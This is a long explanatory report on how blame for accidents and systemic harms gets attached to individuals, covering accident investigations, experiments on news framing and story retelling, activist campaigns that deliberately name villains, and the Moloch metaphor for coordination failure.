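On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. President Donald Trump asked that night why the helicopter had not turned and why the control tower had not told it what to do. Within two days he had also blamed diversity in aviation hiring and written that the helicopter was flying far too high. The helicopter was at about 278 feet on a route with a 200-foot limit.

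In its final conclusions in January 2026, the NTSB put the main blame on the Federal Aviation Administration, which had placed a helicopter route very close to a runway's approach path and had not acted on years of warnings. From late 2021 to the end of 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times. The NTSB also criticised the reliance on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, and it counted this helicopter crew's failure to do so among the causes. The crew's altimeters had probably shown an altitude lower than the helicopter's true one.

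Early blame was accurate about the altitude but misleading about the cause, because even a crew that obeyed the limit exactly could have passed only about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

### How the wording of a report moves blame

Several experiments test whether accident reports encourage people to blame individuals. For *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and two colleagues gave nearly a thousand people each one of three versions of a story about a driver who killed a pedestrian. One version focused on the pedestrian and another on the driver. The third focused on the driver too, but it also described the road and connected the crash to others in the area.

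According to BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists, focusing on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%. That mostly shifts blame from one individual to another. Only the version that connected the crashes made readers look for other causes, and it raised support for pavements, crossings and lower speeds. This agrees with Iyengar's contrast between news about single cases and news about general trends. The change takes little effort, since Goddard and colleagues advise reporters to add local crash figures and check online whether there was a crossing nearby.

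Michael Nees and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the label "human error" in news stories about accidents. Readers who saw the label tended to judge the person involved more culpable and to see more need for punishment. The label can have this effect even when it is accurate, because it leaves out what led to the error.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge invented crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation. The result also counts against the idea that people automatically blame the human, because participants did blame the machine when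 it alone had failed.

### Whether system explanations let people escape

Blaming the system for an accident may leave nobody accountable. Perrow's theory is especially open to this objection because it calls some accidents inevitable. He thought the Babcock & Wilcox managers who delayed the warning had done what they were supposed to do, and that the priority they gave it was wrong only in retrospect. The regulator received about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody could have heeded them all.

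In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Andrew Hopkins (2001) disagreed with Perrow. He argued that ordinary management failures, especially failures to pass on information, explain the accident, and that Perrow's theory fits few others. Perrow wanted to shift blame away from operators, and Hopkins thought that pointing to management failures does this equally well.

Hopkins has the better case on Three Mile Island. The warning described the mistake the operators would make, and it reached the company more than a year before the accident. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) contrasts Perrow with the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, who is also more confident that engineers can manage such risks. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, which suggests that better training and instruments helped. Perrow could still be right that some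 combination of failures will eventually cause an accident despite these improvements. But more people can be held responsible under a system explanation like Hopkins's, because it includes those who ignored the warnings.

Safety specialists have tried to separate excusable errors from blameworthy ones with the idea of a "just culture". In a version by the engineer David Marx, an employer consoles someone who made an honest slip, coaches someone who drifted into a risky habit, and punishes someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. A related check, the substitution test, is whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. The Three Mile Island operators pass it easily, since the crew in Ohio had done the same thing.

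A weakness of the test is that it excuses everyone when everyone takes the same shortcut. It then makes sense to ask the same question about whoever let the habit form. Many people would call a safety driver reckless for looking at her phone against her employer's rules. But her employer had left her alone in the car with little to do, although decades of research had found that people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

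## Why stories about agents survive retelling

Most people hear about an accident through retellings, not from the official report, and each teller leaves something out. A full explanation of Three Mile Island has to include the stuck valve, the misleading light, the gauge that the operators trusted and the warning that the manufacturer never sent. "The operators turned off the water" is much easier to pass on. If people forget mechanisms faster than they forget who did what, a careful explanation could turn into a story about a culprit even if nobody meant to blame anyone.

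### The transmission chain

Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, which resemble the children's game of whispers. One person reads a text and writes it down from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. Researchers then count how many of the original statements remain at each step.

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularised the method in *Remembering* (1932). One of his texts was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story about a man who joins a war party and later dies after learning that his companions were ghosts. As Bartlett's English readers retold it, the story became shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, and the ghosts tended to disappear. Retellers can therefore drop agents too, at least when they find them confusing.

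Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar (2006) used chains of retellings to compare social material with other material. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015), in *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, explain that "social" meant interactions and relationships between several people. The social material could be gossip, such as an illicit affair, or an everyday encounter, such as a person getting directions. The other texts described one individual dealing with the physical environment, or the environment alone. Retellers preserved more of the social material, and did so more accurately, but they preserved gossip no better than everyday encounters. The advantage came from people dealing with one another and not just from the presence of an agent, since a person acting alone also has goals.

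Mesoudi and his colleagues explained this by arguing that human intelligence evolved largely to keep track of relationships. An older experiment by Owens, Bower and Black (1979), which Stubbersfield and colleagues also describe, suggests a simpler explanation. Participants read five episodes from a student's everyday life. Those who were also told that she was pregnant by her professor recalled significantly more of the episodes, probably because her predicament connected them. In a story about a housing shortage, a villain's plan could likewise connect the decisions of lenders, developers and councils, which a reteller would otherwise have to remember one by one.

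Retellers also add goals. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* describes another experiment by Mesoudi and Whiten, in which a text listed small actions such as opening a door and taking a seat. As the text passed from person to person, retellers replaced these actions with "he entered the restaurant" and then "he went to a restaurant", although the original had not stated either goal. The inference was reasonable, because people who open restaurant doors usually want to eat. It becomes a mistake when a reteller summarises the many separate actions behind a systemic harm as if their result had been the goal.

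### Spiders, killers and a gorge

Stubbersfield and colleagues had 20 chains of three people retell urban legends of about 90 words each. Stubbersfield's essay in Evolutionary Studies in Imaginative Culture summarises some of the plots. In a social legend, a man ends up naked in front of his own surprise birthday party. In a survival legend, spiders nest in a woman's hair and kill her. Other legends combined social and survival content. In one of these, a serial killer uses a recording of a crying baby to lure a woman out of her flat. For comparison, participants retold an account of how Cheddar Gorge in England formed.

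Participants remembered the social and combined legends best, then the survival legends, and the account of the gorge worst. That account explains a process without any agents, so the result suggests that explanations of systemic harm may also be hard to remember. But the account is also less surprising than a legend about deadly spiders and describes no threat to anyone, which could also explain why participants remembered it less well.

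Both combined legends involved an attacker, while the social ones involved only embarrassment. Retellers remembered the two types equally well, so the attackers don't seem to have made the legends more memorable.

One combined legend ended by saying that a boy had "apparently" been attacked as part of a gang initiation. Most chains lost the word "apparently" within two retellings, so later versions stated the suspicion as fact. Some retellers also changed "attacked" to "stabbed" or "murdered", which made the harm more specific and usually worse.

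### Bad events and deliberate ones

Bad news has an advantage in retelling even when it has no villain, as with a flood. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) had 92 chains of four people retell a story that contained good, bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived more often than the good ones, and retellers increasingly interpreted the ambiguous events as bad, according to Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling*. Jagiello and Hills gave people balanced information about a technological risk, either nuclear energy or food additives, to pass along a chain. The messages became more negative with each retelling, especially for the topic that people dread more, as Neuroscience News' *Bad News Becomes Hysteria in Crowds* reports.

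*Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment that tested whether malice helps a story survive. It used ten chains of four people and two versions of each story, with the same damage but a different cause. In one story, Nigel returns to his bicycle and finds that a thorn has punctured a tyre or, in the other version, that somebody has slashed it. Across all the stories, retellers preserved the deliberate versions no better than the accidental ones. They didn't preserve the detail that made the act deliberate significantly better either. Stories survived better when they described more virtuous behaviour, but wickedness made no difference. Although this is the closest test of whether retelling favours villains, it had only 40 participants and could have missed a small effect.

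Berl and colleagues had 163 people listen to two invented creation myths, each about 850 words long, and retell them once. Participants recalled about 14% of the statements. Social, negative and survival content was easier to recall, but moral content and statements of cause and effect were not. The moral statements were mostly prohibitions, so that result provides little evidence about how well people remember wicked characters. The result for causes may reflect strict scoring, because a causal statement counted only if the reteller kept a connecting word such as "because". But explanations of systemic harm depend on causal connections. A listener who remembers that brokers earned fees and that banks failed, but not how one led to the other, could fill the gap with a culprit.

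### How a small advantage grows

Even a modest difference in memory becomes large over several retellings. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each reteller keeps a statement about an agent with probability 0.8 and any other statement with probability 0.6. After four retellings, the shares that remain are

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 and 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13.

A text that began with 100 statements about agents and 100 other statements would now contain about 41 about agents and 13 others. Statements about agents would make up roughly three quarters of the text instead of half, even though nobody had invented anything. After ten retellings, about 11 statements about agents would remain, and probably one or none of the others.

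Real chains of retelling probably don't follow this formula exactly. Statements about agents vary in how memorable they are, and so do facts about rivers, so the details that survive the first retelling are probably easier to remember than those that were lost, and the losses should then slow down. In the experiment with urban legends, however, recall was still falling significantly at the third retelling.

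### Being remembered, passed on and believed

People can remember a story without wanting to repeat it, and they can repeat it without believing it. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) recommends studying separately what people choose to read or hear, what they remember and what they choose to pass on. Chain experiments usually measure only memory, because participants have to retell whatever they receive.

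When Stubbersfield and colleagues asked 30 students to rank the same urban legends, the students showed no clear preference for reading or passing on any one type. The headline about the serial killer interested readers most. Students ranked it well above the one about the birthday party, but not significantly above the one about spiders, which have no malice.

Memory matters less when people share stories online, because a button copies every word. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested the same short stories in both retelling and sharing. When people retold the stories in chains of three, they preserved more of a story if it included a negative detail or a threat rather than a neutral detail. A separate group of 1,200 people said whether they would share the stories online. The negative detail made them more willing to share, but the threat did not. Acerbi suggests that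 people's preferences for certain content may affect retelling more than sharing. However, the experiment used only one story for each kind of content, and participants only said what they would share.

Data from real social media show a much clearer advantage for villains. Gehring and Grigoletto (2025), in *Virality*, used language models to identify the characters in 1.15 million Twitter posts about American climate policy from 2010 to 2021 and label them as heroes, villains, victims or neutral. Posts with a hero got 56% more retweets than comparable neutral posts, and posts with a villain got 152% more. Posts that combined a villain with another role also did especially well.

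This is the most direct evidence that villains help messages about a systemic harm spread. Gehring and Grigoletto controlled for the author, the language and how emotional each post was, so strong feelings alone don't explain the result. But nobody assigned villains to posts at random. People may name a villain mostly when a scandal is already in the news, and such posts might have spread widely anyway. Their scheme also allows villains that aren't human, though in an earlier abstract of the paper they report that human characters increased sharing as well.

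They also ran three online experiments with 3,000 people. Participants who read a political narrative remembered its characters and their roles better, but remembered the facts no better. Reading the narrative once changed what they believed about a character, but not which policies they supported.

Moral outrage may be part of why stories about villains get retold. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), the psychologist William Brady and colleagues analysed more than 560,000 Twitter posts about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. Burton, Cruz and Hahn challenged this in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021), which found that the effect did not appear consistently in other collections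 of posts. A model based on such words also performed no better than a deliberately absurd one that counted the letters X, Y and Z.

Sharing can also change what people write. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady et al., 2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. A writer could learn to name culprits in this way, even without preferring such stories at first.

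Outrage doesn't always spread best. Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, studied which New York Times articles readers shared over three months. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, the most shared articles were mostly positive. Emotions that leave people inactive, such as sadness, made articles spread less. A report on a slow decline that nobody caused could therefore spread less because it makes readers sad instead of angry. Dolan (2025), in *Shock events in 2024 presidential campaign reversed typical online behavior*, reports that during the crises of the 2024 American election, partisans engaged more with posts that supported their own side than with hostile ones.

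Bad news also has the advantage of being easier to believe. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, studied whether people believe a claim more readily when it concerns a danger. Stubbersfield's review reports that they do, and that the tendency is stronger in people who see the world as dangerous. The reasoning is the same as for the rustle in the grass that might be a predator. This tendency would make people readier to believe a rumour that landlords are plotting, but also a forecast that the river will flood.

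Stories may also be harder to correct than statistics. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, the economists Robin Musolff, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann found in 2026 that once people learned a piece of information was false, it had almost no influence on them if it was a statistic but continued to affect them if it was a story. They compared stories with statistics, so their result doesn't show that stories with villains are harder to correct than other stories.

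### What written records change

Most laboratory chains involve three or four strangers, each of whom reads a short text once and can't ask questions. Real rumours pass through many more people, so small differences in memory have more time to build up. But people in real conversations can ask what somebody meant, or hear the same story from several sources.

A written record keeps losses from accumulating with each retelling, because people can return to the original. In the invented example, only 13% of the statements without agents survived four retellings. If all four people had read the original instead, each would have remembered 60% of them. Natural selection has no agent and is hard to narrate, but millions of pupils learn about it, partly because each teacher can go back to a textbook. Engineers can likewise consult an accident report decades later, whatever the public remembers.

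Rereading the original does not always correct the story, though. Jagiello and Hills gave some people in their chains the balanced text again, and it did not make their messages less negative. Likewise, a technical report may not sway someone who already has a culprit in mind.

Many people now read a language model's summary of a document instead of the original. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had an early version of ChatGPT retell material from earlier studies, and it favoured social and negative content, as people do. Its retellings may still differ from people's. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* suggests that people recall their own experience of following the events as well as the words. Newer models may preserve more of the original, and a user can ask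 one to keep every causal step, which is harder to ask of a person.

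## Campaigns that choose a villain

Posts about climate policy spread further when they name a villain, so campaigners have a reason to name one. Some organisers and scholars have openly defended the practice, even for harms they knew had many causes.

### Why organisers attack a person

The best-known advice comes from Saul Alinsky, who organised poor neighbourhoods in Chicago and other American cities from the late 1930s. In *Rules for Radicals* (1971) he told organisers to pick a target, "freeze" it, personalise it and polarise the conflict.

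Like Steinbeck's tenant facing the bank, Alinsky was dealing with institutions in which everyone could pass responsibility to someone else. When critics attacked Chicago's mayor for choosing no black nominees for the Board of Education, he answered that he had to pick from a committee's list. The committee could answer that the mayor had the authority to choose. In *Mass Organizing Tactics*, an abridgement of his chapter on tactics, Alinsky conceded that passing the buck is "somewhat legitimate" in a complex city, but he thought a movement that accepted such answers would have nobody to attack.

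Freezing a target means temporarily ignoring everyone else who shares the blame. Alinsky also insisted that the target be a person, because he thought people couldn't feel enough hostility towards City Hall, which is a building, or a corporation, which has no soul. He admired the union leader John L. Lewis, who in the 1930s always attacked Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, rather than the company.

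In the 1960s the Woodlawn Organization, which Alinsky had helped to set up, campaigned against segregation in Chicago's schools and made the superintendent, Benjamin Willis, its target. Alinsky later admitted that Willis could have made a good case for attacking segregated neighbourhoods instead, since children went to school where they lived. Alinsky wrote that he still shivered at the thought of that reply, because changing the neighbourhoods might take fifteen years and his side lacked the power to start. He chose targets partly for their vulnerability, which has little to do with how much of the harm they caused.

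Willis was partly to blame. He put mobile classrooms at overcrowded black schools while some white schools had empty seats, and in October 1963 more than 200,000 pupils stayed home in protest. But the schools remained segregated after he left in 1966, and the city did not reach a desegregation agreement with the federal government until 1980. If we judge a villain's role by whether the harm would continue without him, Willis was a minor contributor.

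Alinsky exaggerated knowingly. He wrote that a leader might judge a case to be 52% right and 48% wrong, but must treat it as 100% right once the decision is made. Followers who hear only the speeches don't know that the leader judged the case to be so close. When liberals pointed out that Willis was a churchgoer and a good family man, Alinsky called it "political idiocy" to mention this during a fight.

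### Anger and its target

The sociologist and activist William Gamson explained why movements need someone to oppose. For *Talking Politics* (1992), he compared news coverage of four issues with working people's conversations about them. He argued that the beliefs that lead people to act together include a sense of injustice, confidence that they can change things, and a "we" that faces a "they". A sense of injustice is a "hot cognition", an emotionally charged judgement, and it requires human beings who helped to cause the suffering. Without an opponent, hunger or disease remains an abstraction. Polletta and Chen (2011) describe a similar view in other research on movements, that a persuasive message needs an obvious "they" who are responsible.

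Gamson set a looser standard for the opponent than Alinsky did. In a later essay, "Constructing Social Protest", he allowed the opponent to be a corporation, a government agency or a group. The opponent needn't be malicious, since greed or indifference can be enough to make people indignant, and it may itself be under pressure from others. By this standard, a campaign about Sandy's eviction could name the banks that refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods without claiming that the banks wanted anyone to be homeless.

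Gamson also warned that a concrete target can hide the conditions that produce a harm. One of the four issues he studied was the decline of American industry. In September 1977 the owners of Youngstown Sheet and Tube, a steel company in Ohio, announced that they would close its largest mill in the area and lay off 4,100 people. They had spent the company's earnings on servicing debt and buying other businesses instead of modernising the plant. When Gamson examined news coverage of the steel industry, he found that it directed anger at the Japanese, who were "taking" American jobs, and at the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose supporters had pressed for costly safety rules. American steel companies' decisions to stop investing were not among the targets, so readers could miss a main cause of the decline.

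Blaming "the system" may be accurate, but it gives people no one to confront, which suits authorities who would rather avoid protest. Gamson advised movements to choose targets who can affect the wider forces behind the harm, and admitted that this is hard.

### An enemy for the climate movement

In his Rolling Stone essay *Global Warming's Terrifying New Math* (2012), the American writer Bill McKibben argued that "movements require enemies" and that the climate movement had lacked one. Nearly everyone benefits from cheap fossil fuel, so campaigning against it had been like trying to build a movement against oneself.

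McKibben based his choice of enemy on three numbers. Governments had agreed to keep warming below 2°C. For a four-in-five chance of doing so, people could release at most about 565 more gigatons of carbon dioxide by the middle of the century. But companies, and countries that act like companies, held reserves of coal, oil and gas that would release 2,795 gigatons if burned, about five times as much. Because the companies' value depended on those reserves, McKibben concluded that they planned to burn them, and he called the industry "Public Enemy Number One". In this report's terms, the companies foresaw the harm without wanting it, like Knobe's chairman, who cared only about profit.

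By the same numbers, removing any single culprit would make little difference. According to McKibben, burning the reserves of ExxonMobil, BP, Gazprom, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell would use up a little over a quarter of the 565 gigatons, or roughly 150. If all six companies and their reserves disappeared, about 2,645 gigatons would remain, still more than four times the limit.

McKibben's remedy, however, was a carbon tax rather than punishment. The money would be shared equally among residents, and the tax would change the prices everybody faces. He cast the industry as an enemy because moral outrage might weaken it enough for such a law to pass. Students could start by pressing universities to sell their fossil-fuel shares, as many universities had sold shares in companies that did business with apartheid South Africa. A campaign can therefore attack particular companies and still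 demand a general rule.

Common Dreams' *Bill McKibben's Rolling Stone Article Was a Hit* (2012) reports that ordinary readers loved the essay but it had little effect on the mainstream media. McKibben's organisation, 350.org, announced in *"The Reckoning" in Rolling Stone* (2012) that much of its work over the next year would follow from his arguments. By 2023, about 1,600 institutions had promised to sell at least some of their fossil-fuel investments, but the United States still had no national carbon tax.

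### Tobacco: a villain partly discovered

The strongest evidence that naming a villain can change behaviour comes from anti-smoking campaigns. Most American teenagers in the 1990s already knew that cigarettes were dangerous, and for some the danger was part of the appeal. Florida's "truth" campaign, which began in 1998 with money from the state's legal settlement with tobacco companies, instead presented the companies as adults who lied to teenagers to make money from them. This made refusing a cigarette the rebellious thing to do.

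A national version followed in 2000. In one advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's New York headquarters to represent the number of Americans who died from smoking each day.

Between 1998 and 2000, smoking in Florida fell from 18.5% to 11.1% among middle-school pupils and from 27.4% to 22.6% among high-school pupils. Cigarette prices also rose in those years, so the decline can't all be credited to the campaign. To separate the effect of the national campaign from other causes, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared parts of the country where its advertisements ran more often with parts where they ran less often. Smoking among American pupils fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and it fell more where the campaign was heavier. They attributed about 22% of the national decline, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign, which amounts to roughly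 300,000 fewer young smokers.

The villain may not explain all of that effect, because the advertisements were also funny, fast and expensive. Philip Morris ran its own campaign at the time, "Think. Don't Smoke", which had no villain. Farrelly and colleagues (2002) found that young people who had seen it were, if anything, more open to smoking, but the study did not randomly assign who saw it.

In an experiment on junk food, Christopher Bryan and colleagues (2019) gave some Texas eighth-graders an exposé of how food companies manipulate children, and gave others ordinary material about healthy eating. For the next three months, boys who had read the exposé bought 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks in the school cafeteria than the other boys. The exposé did not have the same effect on what girls bought.

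The "truth" campaign cast the tobacco companies as villains using evidence from their own files. In 1954 the companies promised in hundreds of newspapers to cooperate with health researchers, then spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking was harmful. A lawyer for Brown & Williamson wrote privately in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they believed it wasn't. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had defrauded the public. The deception was intentional, although the companies foresaw their customers' deaths without wanting them.

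The tobacco companies had tried to avoid being cast as villains. Their 1998 settlement with the states created the foundation behind the national campaign, but barred the foundation from using its education fund to vilify any person or company. Lorillard, a cigarette maker, accused the foundation of breaking this rule and lost in Delaware's Supreme Court in 2006.

### Drunk drivers and litterers

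Choosing a villain can also protect an industry. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield examined how Americans had come to see deaths from drink-driving as the work of the "killer drunk", a reckless and immoral individual. Gusfield accepted that drunk drivers kill people, but argued that this picture made other questions hard to ask, such as why towns license bars that customers can reach only by car, or whether cars and roads could be built so that a driver's mistake is less often fatal. These questions concern people with more influence over the total number of deaths than any one driver has, such as planners, carmakers and brewers.

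Later events only partly support him. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980 by a woman whose daughter had been killed by a repeat offender, made the drunk driver even more of a villain. But it also campaigned for a national drinking age of 21, which Congress in effect imposed in 1984 and which applies to all young drinkers, including those who never drive drunk. Deaths in crashes that involved a driver over today's usual legal limit fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to under 10,000 in 2011, though safer cars account for some of the fall.

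Gusfield's criticism applies better to campaigns against litter. Until the middle of the twentieth century, many Americans returned empty bottles to the shop and got a deposit back. As companies moved to throwaway containers, roadsides filled with rubbish. In 1953 makers of cans and bottles helped found Keep America Beautiful, a group that urged people not to litter. Its famous 1971 television advertisement shows an actor dressed as a Native American shedding a tear after someone throws rubbish from a passing car. The slogan was "People start pollution. People can stop it."

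Drinks and packaging companies meanwhile fought laws that would have brought deposits back. The accusation against litterers was true, but it left out the decision to sell so many drinks in throwaway bottles. According to Gamson, when those in power can't persuade people that nobody is to blame, they can still direct the anger at someone else.

### How researchers study policy stories

Political scientists use the Narrative Policy Framework to compare such campaigns. As Shanahan, Jones and colleagues explain in *The Narrative Policy Framework*, it divides a policy story into a setting, a plot, characters and a moral, which is usually the policy the storyteller wants. The characters may include a victim, a villain who does the harm and a hero who promises to end it. In the "truth" advertisements, the companies are the villain, smokers are the victims and the teenager who refuses to smoke is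 the hero. The framework's definition of a policy story requires only one character, so a story doesn't need a villain.

Researchers also use the framework to study the "devil shift", the tendency of opponents in a political dispute to exaggerate each other's malice and power. Paul Sabatier and two colleagues introduced the term in 1987. One proposed reason for the shift is that people remember defeats better than victories, so each side feels that it keeps losing to a stronger enemy. In the "angel shift", a group plays down villains and stresses its own ability to solve the problem. Shanahan and colleagues measure the two shifts by comparing how often a group casts its opponents as villains with how often it casts itself as the hero. A group that cast its opponents as villains in 15 of its 20 press releases and itself as the hero in 5 would lean heavily towards the devil shift.

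Choosing a villain on purpose differs from the devil shift, because a leader who follows Alinsky's advice knows that the opponent is not wholly wrong. But followers may come to believe what the leader only pretends to believe, and the other side will choose a villain in return.

### Do villains change what people want?

Two experiments with the framework had different results. In Michael Jones's *Cultural Characters and Climate Change* (2013), about 1,500 Americans read either a list of facts about the climate or one of three stories of about 800 words. The same three organisations appeared in every story, one as a hero with a solution and the other two as villains blamed for stalled progress. The hero was the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in the story that favoured carbon trading; the Club of Rome in the one that favoured nuclear power; and the environmental group Ecodefense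 in the one that favoured renewable energy.

The stories changed readers' feelings about villains more than about heroes. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings of an organisation fell by 1.3 to 1.8 points when it was the villain and rose by 0.6 to 1.2 when it was the hero. But people's views on climate change were associated with their feelings about the hero. Among readers of the renewable energy story, perceived personal risk was 0.41 points higher and support for renewables 0.36 points higher for each extra point of liking for the hero, Ecodefense. Feelings about villains had no consistent relationship with people's views, and sometimes the relationship was the opposite of what would be expected. In the nuclear story, for example, people who liked the villain, Cato, more also supported nuclear power more.

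These relationships are correlations among people who read the same story. Someone who already worries about the climate will probably like an environmental group regardless of the story. The villains were political opponents who had blocked a solution, so the experiment didn't test stories in which the villain caused the warming itself.

The villain mattered more in the other experiment. For *Fracking Bad Guys*, Zanocco, Song and Jones (2018) recruited 1,145 people in Oregon and Arkansas to read about fracking, a way of extracting oil and gas by fracturing rock. Again, some people read a list of facts and others read one of three stories. The stories affected which regulations people favoured only indirectly, through their feelings about the villains. In an earlier conference paper, Zanocco and colleagues (2017) reported that the stories significantly changed reactions only to characters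 cast as villains, and suggested that competing effects might explain the pattern.

For example, suppose a story lowers readers' opinion of a gas company by 1.5 points, and each point lost raises support for regulation by 0.2 points. The lower opinion of the company then raises support by 0.3 points. If the story's hostile tone also annoys readers and lowers support by 0.3 points, average support doesn't change. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it randomly assigned the stories but not readers' feelings.

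Every story in both experiments had villains, so neither experiment shows whether adding one helps. Shanahan and colleagues also review experiments that come closer to comparing a villain with a systemic explanation. In one, stories that presented a harm as intentional had some short-term effect on opinion. In another, on American campaign finance, a "mechanical" explanation, which attributes the harm to how a system runs, was more persuasive to people who knew a lot about politics. A campaign aimed at experts may therefore need a villain less than one aimed at the general public.

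In newer studies, villains play a modest role. In Gehring and Grigoletto's 2025 experiments, political stories did not change which policies readers supported. For *How proximity and trust of policy narrators motivate their audience*, Shanahan, DeLeo and colleagues (2026) showed 2,268 people messages about Covid-19 vaccination that had no villain. The reader was the hero, who could protect "yourself", "your circle" or "your community". Each message was attributed to a friend, a doctor, the national health agency or just "someone". The messenger alone made no significant difference, but a friend's advice to protect yourself increased motivation. In an earlier round, messages about protecting one's circle or community had worked better than the one about protecting oneself.

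### What a villain costs

Alinsky set out to polarise people. The American Interest's *Clinton's Alinsky Problem and Ours* (2016) quotes him as teaching that one must polarise in order to organise. Polarisation becomes a problem when a campaign later needs the cooperation of people who feel accused. The philosophy article *Can We Talk* argues that people who hear every concern as an attack on their group resist considering the facts, because the facts might expose them to blame. A driver who hears that oil companies and their customers are wrecking the planet may stop listening before the carbon tax comes up. Plough's *Do Activists Need Enemies* adds that the officials whom student protesters now cast as enemies often share their ideas.

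A campaign against one person or company also tends to produce a remedy limited to what that target can do. Dissent criticised Alinsky in 1967 for offering no national programme for social change. He did tell organisers to have a constructive alternative ready in case the enemy suddenly gave in and asked what to do, but a school superintendent, for example, does not have the power to desegregate a city.

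Gamson also noted that news reports often present a scandal as proof that the system removes its own rotten apples, so after a victory, the removal of the culprits can quickly calm the anger. The calm is justified only to the extent that the harm ends too, and this applies equally to a cigarette maker, an oil company or an AI laboratory.

Blaming a single villain can have mixed results, as it did with the e-cigarette company Juul. By 2019, 27.5% of American high-school pupils vaped, and politicians, parents and the "truth" campaign blamed Juul. The company stopped selling its fruit and mint flavours that autumn. In February 2020 regulators restricted flavours in refill cartridges, the kind Juul sold, but not in disposable e-cigarettes. Many pupils had already begun to switch to disposables. The share of high-school vapers using them rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in early 2020, and by 2021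 a disposable brand, Puff Bar, was the most popular. The share of high-school pupils who vaped still fell to 19.6% in 2020, so the pressure on Juul may have done some good, though other companies took over many of its customers.

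## Moloch and blind gods: personifying coordination failure

"Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, personifies coordination failure as Moloch, a god to whom the ancient Canaanites supposedly sacrificed children. In a coordination failure, everyone ends up worse off because each party follows its own incentives. Campaigners usually choose a villain that exists, but Alexander did not believe in Moloch.

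### A thousand fish farms

One of the essay's examples comes from an older piece, which Alexander reposted as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017) with a warning that it no longer fully matched his views. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake. Each would make $1,000 a month in profit if the water were clean, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If *n* farms have no filter, a farm with a filter earns 700 − *n* dollars a month and a farm without one earns 1,000 − *n*.

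| Farms without filters | Each farm with a filter earns | Each farm without one earns | The whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Alexander's figures are right, except that farmers who disconnect their filters gain $299, not the $300 he gives, because a farmer's own waste costs him a dollar too. The gain is the same however many others are filtering, so disconnecting is always profitable for the individual farmer. But it also costs the other 999 farms a dollar each, so the farms together lose a net $700. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they did when everybody filtered.

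In Alexander's story, a farmer called Steve is the first to disconnect his filter. He regrets the result and persuades the others to sign a pact. Only Mike refuses. He earns $999 while everyone else earns $699, and the others gradually follow him. Alexander concludes that the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. Steve and Mike are poor villains because any other farmer had the same reason to disconnect.

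### From child sacrifice to skyscrapers

The Book of Leviticus forbids the Israelites to give their children to Moloch. Readers long took this to be the name of a god, and from the Middle Ages onwards they often pictured him with a bull's head and hands stretched out over a fire. In 1935 Otto Eissfeldt pointed out that inscriptions in Punic, a language closely related to Hebrew, use the same consonants for a type of sacrifice. A growing number of scholars now think the biblical word also meant the sacrifice, though others still think it named a god. If Eissfeldt was right, Moloch began as a practice that later readers turned into a person.

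Allen Ginsberg made Moloch modern in the poem "Howl", written in 1954 and 1955. The first part describes friends destroyed by madness, drugs and poverty. In the second part, Ginsberg asks what destroyed them and answers "Moloch", a god he builds from skyscrapers, factories, banks, prisons and armies. After taking peyote, he had seen the front of a San Francisco hotel as a monstrous face. He also credited Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), in which a huge machine turns into Moloch and swallows workers.

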